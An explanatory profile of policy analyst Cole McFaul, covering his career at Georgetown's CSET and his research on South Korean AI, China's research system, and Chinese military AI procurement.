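# Cole McFaul: career and research on China and technology at Georgetown's CSET

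## Who is Cole McFaul, and what posts has he held?

Cole McFaul is an American policy analyst who studies China's science and technology and the Chinese military's use of artificial intelligence (AI). He published most of his work while at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Washington. CSET's list of his publications begins in March 2023. He rose from research analyst to senior research analyst at CSET, and in 2025 he also became an Andrew W. Marshall Fellow, a two-year appointment for work on long-term strategic questions. He left CSET in 2026, most likely between late April and late July.

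The People's Liberation Army (PLA) and export controls come up throughout McFaul's work. The PLA is all of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force. Export controls are US government rules that forbid companies to sell certain technology abroad or require them to get a licence first. Much of McFaul's later writing deals with what the PLA buys and from whom, and he has used his findings to argue for limits on China's access to the chips that train and run AI models.

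### Education and first research posts

McFaul has a B.A. in political science and an M.A. in East Asian studies, both from Stanford University. Before joining CSET, he did research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large Washington think tank, and at Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center. According to CSET, he studied the political economy of China's "international engagement strategies", roughly the mix of money and politics behind Chinese lending, investment and diplomacy abroad.

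That biography does not give years for the degrees, job titles for the two research posts, or the order in which he held those posts. Two other versions do not add these details. Hannachi (2026) introduced McFaul in the same words when he was the guest on the podcast episode *China's Military-Civil Fusion and The Global AI Race*. (Military-civil fusion is China's strategy of tying its civilian and defence sectors together so that the military can use civilian technology.) The profile on the Atlantic Council's *Cole McFaul* page is nearly identical. The three are therefore one account of his early career, probably supplied by McFaul or CSET, and do not independently confirm each other.

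### What CSET does

CSET was founded in January 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It gives decision-makers research on what new technologies mean for security. In *Who We Are*, CSET describes itself as non-partisan and says it aims to advise national security policymakers. It reaches them through reports, public events, a newsletter and testimony to Congress.

CSET's data scientists work alongside its policy analysts and keep nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis. CSET also translates foreign-language documents about AI into English. McFaul's most widely reported studies depended on this support. For the first, in 2025, he and his colleagues used 2,857 public notices of AI-related Chinese defence contracts, which a single analyst would struggle to collect and sort.

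CSET also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, a free website that it launched in 2022 to let outsiders use some of its data. One of the site's tools, Scout, helps readers find Chinese-language writing on science and technology. Others map the world's research literature and patents, or trace the supply chain for advanced computer chips. McFaul's April 2026 article on American chips and the PLA appeared on the Observatory's blog.

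### His posts at CSET, 2023 to 2026

No public biography gives the date McFaul joined CSET. The earliest item on his staff page is "Lessons From the Ukraine-Russia War", a March 2023 article he wrote with his colleague Jaret C. Riddick for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Articles take time to write and edit, so he had probably joined by the start of that year.

His first CSET publications were mainly about AI and Chinese science, and his studies of the Chinese military came later. CSET published his brief on South Korea's AI industry in August 2023. He also wrote on US-South Korean cooperation in AI for the National Bureau of Asian Research, another American research institute. His long report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the largest of China's state research organisations, came out in October 2024. A study of contracts awarded by Chinese defence bodies followed in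 September 2025, and a study of documents in which PLA units say what they want to buy followed in February 2026.

The date of McFaul's promotion to senior research analyst is uncertain because two notices of his Andrew W. Marshall Foundation fellowship give him different titles. The foundation's announcement, which CSET also published, lists him as a research analyst, while CSET's own one-line notice lists him as a senior research analyst. Neither is dated, but CSET lists its news in chronological order. Its notice appears above a March 2025 item on McFaul's page and below a July 2025 report on the page of his co-author Sam Bresnick, so the fellowship was probably announced between those months. McFaul may have changed titles around then, or the foundation may have used an old one. He was a senior research analyst by March 2026, when Hannachi's podcast appeared.

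The fellowship is named after Andrew Marshall, who for four decades ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's small internal office that compares the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals. Marshall and Jaymie Durnan founded the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, whose fellowship programme began in 2021. The first fellow, also at CSET, was Benjamin Chang, a doctoral student at MIT who worked on AI and the military balance. Fellows have wide freedom to choose their topic, and the foundation expects them to "break new analytical ground", according to CSET's *The Andrew W. Marshall Foundation Launches Fellow Program*. The second fellow, Owen Daniels, already worked at CSET when he received a two-year term for 2022 to 2024. CSET said at the time that the award provided "time, space, resources, and guidance".

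McFaul and Bresnick received their fellowships for 2025 to 2027. Both kept their existing posts at CSET, so the fellowship added a title and support to McFaul's job. Igor Mikolic-Torreira, then CSET's director of analysis, said the two used Chinese sources, ranging from academic writing to contract data, to learn how the PLA thinks about AI and how Chinese research and industry turn that thinking into weapons and other capabilities.

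The foundation listed three subjects McFaul was working on at the time: the companies and institutes that supply China's military with AI, China's basic research system, and the role of its technology-focused stock exchanges in developing new technology. The first led to the military contract studies. CSET's list of his work includes nothing on the stock exchanges, so that project either stayed unfinished or became part of other work.

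### The people he worked with

McFaul wrote nearly all of his longer CSET studies with colleagues, most often Sam Bresnick. Bresnick's CSET page lists his fields as the national security uses of AI, U.S.-China technology competition, and Chinese technology policy. He came from Carnegie China, where he had worked on Chinese foreign policy and East Asian security, and he has testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology companies' ties to China. The two also wrote opinion articles together, one for *Barron's* on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, one for *Foreign Policy* on civilian technology in China's military, and one for *The Hill* against relaxing export controls on AI chips.

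Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow who specialises in military applications of AI, was their co-author on the February 2026 study of what PLA units wanted to buy and on a March 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Daniel Chou, a data scientist, co-wrote the 2025 contract study.

Emily Weinstein and Hanna Dohmen also co-wrote the report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Weinstein had studied China's research system, its recruitment of scientific talent and its acquisition of foreign technology, according to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* page. Dohmen, a senior research analyst at CSET, wrote *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (2024), a memo for policymakers on how China seeks influence in developing countries through technology. Riddick's listed work with McFaul is the 2023 article on the war in Ukraine.

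### The Atlantic Council fellowship

McFaul is or was a nonresident fellow, an outside affiliate who normally has a main job elsewhere, at the Global China Hub of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Weinstein was a nonresident fellow there before him. Dohmen wrote her memo for the Atlantic Council after a private workshop that the hub helped convene in July 2024.

The Atlantic Council gives no start or end date for McFaul's fellowship. He had begun working for the hub by 16 April 2025, when the council launched a report by him and Peter Engelke at an event, but he may not have been a fellow yet. The council still listed him on 30 August 2026, with "research analyst" as his CSET title. That title was at least several months out of date and had not been corrected after he left CSET, so the listing is weak evidence that the fellowship was still running.

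*Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*, an Atlantic Council report by McFaul and Engelke, returns to the subject of McFaul's first research posts, China's dealings with other countries. They argue that policymakers in Washington watch which country has the better technology and pay too little attention to whose technology other countries adopt. Their case study is AI, which requires data centres and fast networks. Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE have built these across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The companies tend to sell several layers of a system as one package, which makes it hard for customers to change supplier later. McFaul and Engelke expect this existing infrastructure, and the difficulty of switching, to help the same companies sell AI.

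To measure how much had been built, they took a public dataset of Chinese development finance compiled by AidData, a research group, and kept the information and communications projects worth more than $1 million. A language model flagged the candidates, and a person checked every one. This left over 750 projects in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021, with more than $70 billion in financing, investments and grants.

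McFaul and Engelke attribute China's success partly to state money. Chinese lenders often require borrowers to buy from Chinese firms, and Chinese suppliers reportedly undercut American and European ones by 30 to 40 percent. The two also credit the firms with paying attention to their customers. Transsion, the largest smartphone company in Africa, sells many models for under $100 and gives its phones several SIM card slots because network coverage is patchy and many people switch between prepaid plans.

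The numbers are good evidence that Chinese firms built a great deal of the developing world's digital infrastructure, but weaker evidence about AI. The finance data stop in 2021, before the current generation of AI products, and new commitments had begun to fall in 2020. McFaul and Engelke acknowledge the decline and say it is unclear how much Chinese suppliers depend on state finance. Their argument linking networks to AI sales relies mainly on reasoning about how the technology fits together, with some support from a separate count of Chinese technology firms' projects abroad and from Huawei and ZTE products that already include AI.

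### Leaving CSET

Neither CSET nor McFaul appears to have announced his departure, so its date has to be inferred from changes in CSET's publications. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, dated 20 April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick still gave McFaul's two CSET titles in the present tense. They also promised further CSET research on the PLA's purchases of language models "in the coming months", which suggests that he had no public plan to leave. By 29 July his name was missing from CSET's *Our Team*, which still listed Bresnick, Probasco, Dohmen and Chou. By 7 August his biography began with "was", although the same sentence still said that he "mainly focuses" on technology competition in Asia.

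All of this is consistent with McFaul leaving between 20 April and 29 July 2026, but that is an inference. Organisations often update staff pages late, so he could have left well before his name disappeared, and an author's note can go slightly out of date before publication. Bresnick's publication list gives some indirect support for a departure in the spring or early summer. It has dozens of entries after the April article, running into autumn 2026, and none names McFaul.

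He left with at least several months of the 2025–2027 fellowship remaining. CSET described both his fellowship and his staff post in the past tense, while Bresnick still held his own fellowship in October. Whether McFaul gave up his fellowship or made some other arrangement with the foundation is not public.

CSET names no new employer for McFaul, and general web and news coverage of him shows no later post. CSET does sometimes record where its former staff go. Its page for Weinstein, for example, gives her next post as senior adviser in the part of the US Commerce Department that oversees export controls. From the beginning, CSET aimed to prepare its staff for careers in policymaking, and by its third anniversary 19 former staff and students had gone into public service.

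## What did he find about South Korea, scientific talent and China's research system?

Much of McFaul's work before the military contract studies is about what makes a country strong in science and technology. He and his colleagues usually studied this by counting chip factories, patents, research papers and graduates. They found that South Korea was strong in chipmaking and AI patents but short of investment and, increasingly, of skilled workers. They also found that the Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes more highly cited science than any other institution. In 2025 McFaul argued publicly that the United States was risking its lead by cutting research funding, and he defended the value of Chinese students. His 2023 essay with Riddick is on a different subject, the war in Ukraine.

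### South Korea's AI industry

In *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (2023), McFaul, Husanjot Chahal, Rebecca Gelles and Margarita Konaev judged the country on hardware, patents, investment, research and talent.

For hardware, they used industry data on chip factory capacity. AI systems need logic chips, which do the calculations, and memory chips, which hold the data. In 2021 Samsung had 31 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, and Taiwan's TSMC had nearly all the rest. Factories in South Korea had half of the world's capacity to make DRAM, the memory a computer uses while running. These figures cover chips for all uses, including phones, so they show that South Korea could supply AI developers but not how much it supplied them.

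Almost 59 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022 went to China. McFaul and his colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of dependence, because many chips go there only for assembly and testing and then leave again. Korean-owned factories in China are a clearer vulnerability. SK Hynix reportedly made 48 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi, China, and US export controls threatened to cut such plants off from American equipment. The brief's most specific advice to Washington was to give Korean chipmakers time to adjust, such as by extending their one-year exemptions. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department authorised the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK Hynix to receive many controlled items, according to Lee and Strub (2024), in *U.S.-ROK Tech Cooperation*, but there is no evidence that the brief influenced the decision.

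South Korea ranked third in AI patents, behind China and the United States, with 13,720 granted between 2010 and 2021. The ranking partly reflects differences between countries in patent law and in how readily inventors file. South Korea ranked only 11th in the number of AI papers and 14th in citations, which suggests that the patent ranking alone overstates its position.

South Korea's investment figures were weaker still. In August 2022 the business database Crunchbase listed 564 privately held AI companies in South Korea, 852 in Japan and 15,410 in the United States. Korean AI companies raised about $3 billion in disclosed deals between 2010 and 2021. Many deals had no public price, so McFaul and colleagues estimated each missing price using the median for deals of the same stage, country and year, which brought the total to about $7 billion. Even the lower figure makes the market look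 stronger than it was, because more than half of it is the $1.725 billion that the American company Match Group paid for one Korean firm, Hyperconnect, in 2021. A purchase like that pays the owners and does not necessarily give the company money to grow.

The workforce problem lay mostly in the future. The number of new doctorates in AI-related fields rose by 47 percent between 2011 and 2021, but a Korean policy institute expected the number of graduate students in science and engineering to start falling around 2025 as the population aged. Women earned only 12 percent of AI-related doctorates in 2021. The country was not making up the difference from abroad either. It never issued more than 21,400 of its main skilled-work visas in a year, and three quarters of the South Koreans who earned doctorates in the United States between 2012 and 2017 planned to stay there.

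### Cooperation between Washington and Seoul

McFaul returned to the subject of South Korea in March 2024, in the volume edited by Lee and Strub for the National Bureau of Asian Research. He wrote by himself the section on American AI policy, and he wrote a list of policy options with Ahram Moon, who had written the section on South Korea.

McFaul argued that the United States could not set the rules for AI by itself. China had published its own proposal for governing AI in October 2023, and he wanted Washington to agree on standards with its allies before Chinese ones spread. South Korea looked like a good partner because both governments preferred light regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required companies to report on potentially dangerous models only if training had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations. No model in use at the time had reached that threshold,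 and McFaul expected the rule to affect only a few of the richest companies.

He saw several obstacles to cooperation with the United States. South Korea did not belong to the G7, NATO or the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia), and Washington might prefer to work on AI through those groups. Only 31 percent of South Korean AI papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 45 percent of American ones. He and Moon proposed regular high-level meetings, joint work on standards, more academic exchanges and shared research. The chapter does not estimate what these modest proposals would cost or achieve.

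In it, McFaul also cited the 2023 brief for an estimate that American investors had put $3.8 billion into South Korean AI companies. That figure may overstate American investment, because the brief's totals are for deals in which Americans took part and can include other investors' money. The Hyperconnect purchase alone accounts for almost half of the $3.8 billion.

The policies he described have since changed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. South Korea's parliament had not passed the AI Basic Act when McFaul wrote, but it was law by September 2025, when the government issued draft detailed rules. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the act's broad definitions and blunt triggers for regulation. A shared preference for light regulation is therefore a weaker basis for cooperation than it was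 in 2024.

### Counting science graduates

CSET also lists *The Global Distribution of STEM Graduates* among McFaul's work. This short paper compares how many students graduate in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in different countries, updating a 2016 World Economic Forum ranking with data for 2020. The earlier top seven were China, India, the United States, Russia, Iran, Indonesia and Japan. By 2020 Brazil and Mexico had overtaken Iran and Japan. Over five years, the number of STEM graduates had grown by about 26 percent in Brazil and about 30 percent in Mexico, but had hardly changed in Japan.

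More than 40 percent of China's graduates had studied a STEM subject, the highest share of any country in the comparison. The American share was 20 percent, lower than in Mexico or France. The article recommended making STEM courses easier to enter at American colleges, including two-year community colleges, and continuing to let foreigners with advanced STEM degrees immigrate.

A count like this reveals little about skill, because it treats a two-year associate degree and a doctorate as one graduate each and does not show how good the teaching was or where the graduates went to work. China also awarded the most science and engineering doctorates of any country in 2022 (53,400, according to NCSES's *International Comparisons and Global Competitiveness*, a US government statistical report), so its lead does not come only from shorter degrees. In his 2024 chapter, McFaul adjusted for population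 by giving the number of bachelor's degrees in engineering per 100,000 people of working age: about 290 in South Korea, 144 in China and 118 in the United States. By that measure, China's advantage over the United States is fairly small, and South Korea is far ahead of both.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

McFaul's longest study of Chinese science, *Fueling China's Innovation* (2024), examines what the Chinese Academy of Sciences does and how much it matters. He wrote it with Dohmen, Bresnick and Weinstein.

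The Academy was founded in November 1949 and reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. It has 115 research institutes, runs two universities and helps run a third. By its own count, it employs around 71,000 people, most of them researchers, and has about 79,000 graduate students.

In its early decades, the Chinese Academy of Sciences followed the Soviet model and helped China build nuclear bombs, missiles and satellites. In 1965 the Communist Party told it to develop a guidance computer for long-range missiles. The six institutes that did the work later formed a microelectronics institute in Xi'an. ZTE, one of the companies building networks in McFaul and Engelke's Global South report, grew out of that institute in the early 1980s.

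Government funding fell in the 1980s, and the Academy neglected basic research, which seeks knowledge rather than a specific product. The recovery began in the late 1990s with a 12-year reform called the Knowledge Innovation Program. The Academy turned some institutes into companies and reorganised others whose work overlapped. It also judged its researchers more strictly and recruited scientists from abroad. By 2023 it was spending 62.8 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) a year on basic research, 28 percent of the national total. That total was relatively small, since basic research made up only about 5 percent of China's research and development spending in a 2018 comparison, against 16 percent in the United States.

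#### Research

McFaul and colleagues measured the Academy's output using two collections of papers. They used one, mostly in English, to compare the Academy with foreign institutions, and the other, mostly in Chinese, for comparisons within China. Academy scientists often list only their institute on papers, so the researchers matched institutes to the Academy to include work that a simple search for its name would have missed.

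They counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top 10 percent for its field and year, to filter out the weak papers that Chinese scientists have had strong incentives to publish. By this measure, the Academy still ranked first in the world. Its output of highly cited STEM papers more than doubled between 2010 and 2022, and in 2018 it passed the whole University of California system in papers in the top 1 percent. The data company Clarivate separately listed 39 of the world's most cited researchers at the Academy in 2014 and 211 in 2023, second only to Harvard.

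The Academy's size explains part of its high rankings. It spent more than $15 billion on research and development in 2022 and Harvard about $1.3 billion, yet Harvard had more of the most cited researchers. The Academy compares better with the California system, which has a larger total budget and more staff. McFaul and his colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust their rankings for money or staff. The rankings are good evidence that the Academy produces a great deal of influential science, but they do not show that it uses its resources well. When the report was published, no Academy scientist had won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

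The same problem affects the figures within China. The institutes together published 178,318 STEM papers in the Chinese-language collection between 2010 and 2021, more than three times as many as the runner-up, Tongji University. But that compares 115 institutes with one university, and the average institute published only about 1,550. Eight institutes produced half of the Academy institutes' AI papers, probably because headquarters tells each institute to choose one research direction and a few priorities within it.

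#### Companies and policy

The Academy turns research into business by licensing technology, doing contract research, opening its laboratories to companies and investing in startups. In 1984 its Institute of Computing Technology gave 11 of its researchers seed money to start the company that became Lenovo, now one of the world's largest computer makers. Students at one of the Academy's universities started the voice-recognition company iFLYTEK in 1999 with a prototype from a laboratory there. The university's holding company was still iFLYTEK's fourth-largest shareholder when the report came out, and iFLYTEK employees advised doctoral students part-time.

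McFaul and his colleagues chose well-known successes and had no count of failed companies, so these cases show how the system works when it succeeds but not how often it does. They acknowledge that the Academy's overall contribution needs more study.

The Academy influences policy largely through its academicians, an elite of roughly 800 senior scientists. Their recommendations led China to create its main fund for basic science, and Academy proposals led to two large state research programmes. In 2024, 20 academicians sat on the Communist Party's 205-member Central Committee, up from eight in the 2012–2017 term. A former vice president of the Academy was minister of science and technology.

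McFaul and his colleagues think the three roles may conflict. Scientists under pressure to earn money may drop basic research that has no obvious product. An organisation that advises the government on science policy may also oppose reforms that would be good for Chinese science but bad for itself. This argument from incentives is plausible, but the report gives no recent example of either problem.

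The report recommends that US policymakers understand the Academy better but proposes no particular restrictions. Its appendix shows that existing restrictions were uneven. Five of the institutes were on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. These included two of the Academy's three leading publishers of AI research, but not the third, the Institute of Automation. McFaul's later work also describes the Academy as a supplier of AI to the military. In February 2025, Hanna Dohmen cited the report in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (Dohmen 2025, *Hanna Dohmen Testimony*).

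### Research cuts and student visas

McFaul wrote *Washington's science cuts are a gift to Beijing* for The Hill in early 2025, as the Trump administration was dismissing staff at federal science agencies. He argued that China had spent decades copying the American research system, which the United States was now weakening. China modelled its basic science fund on the US National Science Foundation in 1986. In 2014 it adopted the American practice of paying "indirect costs", the part of a grant that covers shared expenses such as laboratory upkeep and electricity. The administration was proposing to cap those payments at 15 percent for grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. It had also frozen some of the agency's funding, and McFaul wrote that leading universities were already admitting fewer graduate students and pausing hiring as a result.

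He focused mainly on people, noting that federal money supported 83,000 graduate students in science and engineering. He doubted that companies would replace that money, since they favour research with a quick commercial use. He conceded that the agencies had inefficiencies and that annual budgets are a poor fit for long projects. He also wanted the US government to follow China's example by steering more investment into technologies that matter for national security.

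In The Hill, McFaul wrote that "all indicators" showed a more capable competitor than ever before. He and his co-authors had been more cautious in the Academy report, where they warned that the Academy's success did not prove China's model better than anyone else's. China's leader was also less confident in June 2024, when Xi (2024), in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, warned an audience that included the Academy's academicians that China was still weak in original innovation and talent. The party journal *Qiushi* led with the speech in its issue of 1 April 2025. Bishop (2025), in *Xi Jinping is investing in China's science and technology research*, contrasted it with the American cuts, much as McFaul had contrasted the two countries.

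Some scientists have since moved to China, as McFaul feared. In November 2025 The Spokesman-Review reported that Trump's return to office had sped up the flow of scholars from the United States to China. But the movement was already a decade old, and one American biologist in the story had taken his post in China in 2023, before the cuts.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". McFaul spoke to NPR for *Rubio's move to revoke Chinese students' visas sparks condemnation* (WUTC, 2025). A 2022 CSET study had found that about 90 percent of Chinese nationals who came to the United States to study STEM between 2000 and 2015 stayed to work after graduating, which McFaul called "a really important force multiplier". He said America's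 "No. 1 advantage" in technology competition with China was its open research system and its ability to attract foreign students, far fewer of whom go to China.

The administration argued that Chinese students take American know-how home and can help steal intellectual property while in the United States. *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) reports that Senator Jim Risch, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, went further. He said that Chinese officials question students who return and can threaten the families of those who do not, so every student is in effect an agent of the Chinese Communist Party.

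McFaul's 90 percent stay rate describes students who arrived by 2015, when Chinese universities had less to offer them. A high stay rate shows that the United States gains many scientists, but if Risch is right about families, people who stay can also come under pressure. However, Ambrose quotes Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a national panel on research security, as saying she knew of no evidence that pressure on families had caused any significant loss of scientific information. She defended narrower limits, such as MIT's refusal to take postdoctoral researchers from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven Chinese universities with close military ties. The United States had barred graduate students with links to certain military-connected institutions since 2020. McFaul's comments are compatible with this kind of screening but count against a broad ban. The loss of talent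 from such a ban is much better documented than the harm it would prevent.

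## What did his studies of Chinese military contracts find?

McFaul's two studies of Chinese military purchasing found that hundreds of civilian companies and universities sell AI-related products to the PLA, although state-owned defence groups still receive the largest share of the money. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined who won contracts, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined what PLA units wanted to buy. Both studies use public documents from 2023 and 2024, which are good evidence of the PLA's interests but weak evidence of its current capabilities.

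### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the latest form of an old Chinese policy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission for it with Xi as director. Xi wants the PLA to use civilian technology and civilian companies to compete for defence contracts that once went almost entirely to state-owned groups.

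American officials have often described the policy as compulsory. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies had to share technology with the military "under penalty of law". McFaul and his colleagues describe incentives instead. Military work can pay better than the crowded civilian market, registered suppliers get subsidies, and a small public contract can lead to larger ones that the PLA never advertises. Both accounts could be true, and award notices do not show whether a company felt obliged to bid.

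The term "military-civil fusion" has almost vanished from Chinese government documents. In *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article for The Diplomat, Ryan Martinson dates Xi's last public use of it to 2019 and notes that the five-year plan published in March 2026 leaves it out. He argues that Beijing hid the policy because of American countermeasures but did not drop it. The party kept it in its charter in 2022, and some provincial military-civil fusion offices were still open in 2025. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) describes a newer and opaque policy called National Strategic Integration, which also aims to join the civilian and military systems. Contract records are useful because they document purchases, whatever Beijing calls the policy.

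### From public notices to 338 suppliers

An award notice names the organisation that won a military contract and often gives the price. To find the notices related to AI, McFaul and colleagues searched Chinese procurement documents for terms such as "machine learning" and "swarm". They then compared each candidate's project title with longer lists of AI and non-AI words, and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, judge whether the notice met their definition of AI-related. A person decided the cases where the two checks disagreed. This produced 2,857 notices.

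Their broad definition covered drones, robots, specialised chips and the collection or labelling of data, but excluded medical systems. The title words included "data", "server" and "drone". Some of the contracts may therefore involve little AI. The language model also extracted the winners, bidders and prices. The researchers checked a sample of its output by hand but do not give an error rate.

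3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely only at those that won two or more. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent when the subsidiary disclosed the link, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. They then sorted the 338 into state-owned enterprises (companies that themselves reported state ownership), nontraditional vendors (companies that did not), and research institutions (universities and laboratories outside the state-owned companies).

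| Category | Organisations | Contracts won | Total known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The averages cover only contracts with a published price. Dividing state-owned enterprises' $242.9 million total by their $747,340 average gives roughly 325 priced contracts. The other 21 percent of their contracts had no published price.

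### Who supplies the most?

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises won 2.4 times as much money because their average contract was more than four times as large. There were six times as many nontraditional vendors as state-owned enterprises, but each vendor won only about three contracts on average, compared with about ten for each state-owned enterprise.

Counting contracts gives a drone simulator the same weight as a command system, so the count mainly shows how many suppliers the PLA deals with. Contract value is a better measure of which suppliers it depends on, although more than a quarter of the notices list no price.

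The results also depend on how McFaul and his colleagues categorised the contract winners. They counted research institutes run by state-owned defence groups as state-owned enterprises. These institutes won $132.9 million, more than half of the state-owned total. If they had been counted as research institutions, that category would have ranked first by value, with about $176 million.

The table does not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. Many are probably small companies, so the table may understate nontraditional vendors' share. But these organisations won only about $148 million of the $535.5 million in known contracts. Even if all of them were nontraditional vendors, the vendors' total would barely exceed that of the state-owned enterprises.

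China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars, drones and command systems, won 90 contracts from 155 bids, the most of any state-owned enterprise. (The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, but they were worth only $19.8 million.) CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. One institute, in Nanjing, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use large amounts of data. That was about a twentieth of the known total for all 243 vendors.

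iFLYTEK Digital was the most successful nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Its links to the voice-recognition company iFLYTEK make it an awkward example of an outsider. iFLYTEK owned it until 2021, then reportedly sold its shares to a group that ultimately benefited iFLYTEK executives. The United States had put iFLYTEK on the Entity List in 2019, and a state university owned part of the company. iFLYTEK Digital counted as nontraditional because it did not report such ties itself.

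East China Normal University in Shanghai is a better example of a new kind of supplier. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their military links, listed it as "low risk". Yet the university won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the institute rated 14 as medium or low risk and had no entry for another eight. A company or university that used these ratings to screen Chinese partners would have missed some PLA suppliers.

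### How far the evidence goes

The $535.5 million is a tiny fraction of China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The notices exclude classified purchases, and McFaul and colleagues warn that they may not represent the PLA's AI buying as a whole. The state-owned groups, which still face little competition for major weapons, probably won a larger share of the missing contracts, so the public notices likely overstate the role of small companies.

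Self-reported ownership has a similar effect. The researchers acknowledge that many vendors "almost certainly" have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, is one of the first known companies outside state ownership to sell the PLA a complete weapon system, the TB-001 combat drone. But a former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two regional governments invested heavily in it.

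The bidding figures are even weaker evidence. Vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, almost the same as the 63 percent for state-owned enterprises, and McFaul and colleagues treat this as a sign of real competition. But each notice lists at most three bidders, so many losing bids are missing. The comparison also covers only organisations that won at least twice, which excludes the roughly 2,000 bidders that won nothing. If most of those bidders were small companies, the true success rate for small companies is much lower.

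The report also gives the increase in notices, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, as 16 percent, when it is about 20 percent. The researchers say that missing notices from early 2023 prevent firm conclusions about the trend, but a page later they write that the PLA "significantly expanded" its purchases. The more cautious statement is safer, since the PLA may simply have published more of its notices.

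The study has no data from before 2023, so it cannot measure whether the PLA's supplier base has broadened. Two thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, but the PLA may also have bought from young companies in earlier years. For a comparison with those years, the researchers rely on older work, which found that state-owned groups won the overwhelming majority of military contracts. The researchers also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern they found.

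### Advice and reactions

Most of the vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions. Possible responses include restricting all of them or cutting ties with Chinese universities altogether. American universities had already begun to pull back. After a congressional report in September 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua.

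McFaul and colleagues warn against blanket restrictions, which could end useful research and weaken American science. They want the US government to coordinate with its allies and fund better tools to judge the risk of each relationship. Their position fits McFaul's defence of Chinese students earlier in 2025. However, they do not say how much military work should disqualify a university, which is the hard part of judging case by case.

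In a Wall Street Journal article about the study, quoted by CSET, McFaul said the range of technologies pointed to "our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". Bresnick complained of momentum towards a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

Some of the coverage claimed more than the study did. In *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025), the news site Defense One wrote that China was "working to trick consumers around the world into buying products" that strengthen its military. The study has no evidence of such a plan. A news agency story, *China's deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* (Daily Excelsior, 2025), quotes the researchers as writing that China had "to some degree, succeeded" in creating competition among defence suppliers. They had written only that their findings "could indicate" this. Army Recognition's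 *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* was more balanced, noting that state-owned groups still dominated by contract value.

The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the study, and there has been little direct scholarly debate about it. In October 2025, Bresnick and McFaul made their argument in an essay for *Foreign Policy*. According to CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025), the essay describes China as rapidly bringing civilian technology into its military through military-civil fusion. This is a firmer claim about cause than the study made.

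### What the PLA asked for

The 2026 study uses requests for proposals (RFPs), public documents in which a military unit describes what it wants and invites bids. RFPs come before any purchase and usually describe the product in more detail than award notices do. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs with much the same method as the 2025 study. The language model translated the RFPs, and the researchers read a large share themselves and checked the original Chinese. They did not match requests to contracts, so comparing the 9,000 requests with the 2,857 awards does not give a success rate.

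They concentrated on systems for gathering information, communicating, commanding forces and finding targets. Many requests were for decision-support software, which helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. Some PLA units wanted tools that would collect news, social media posts and business data and predict political tension or unrest. Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think such software appeals to the PLA partly because its leaders doubt their officers' judgement.

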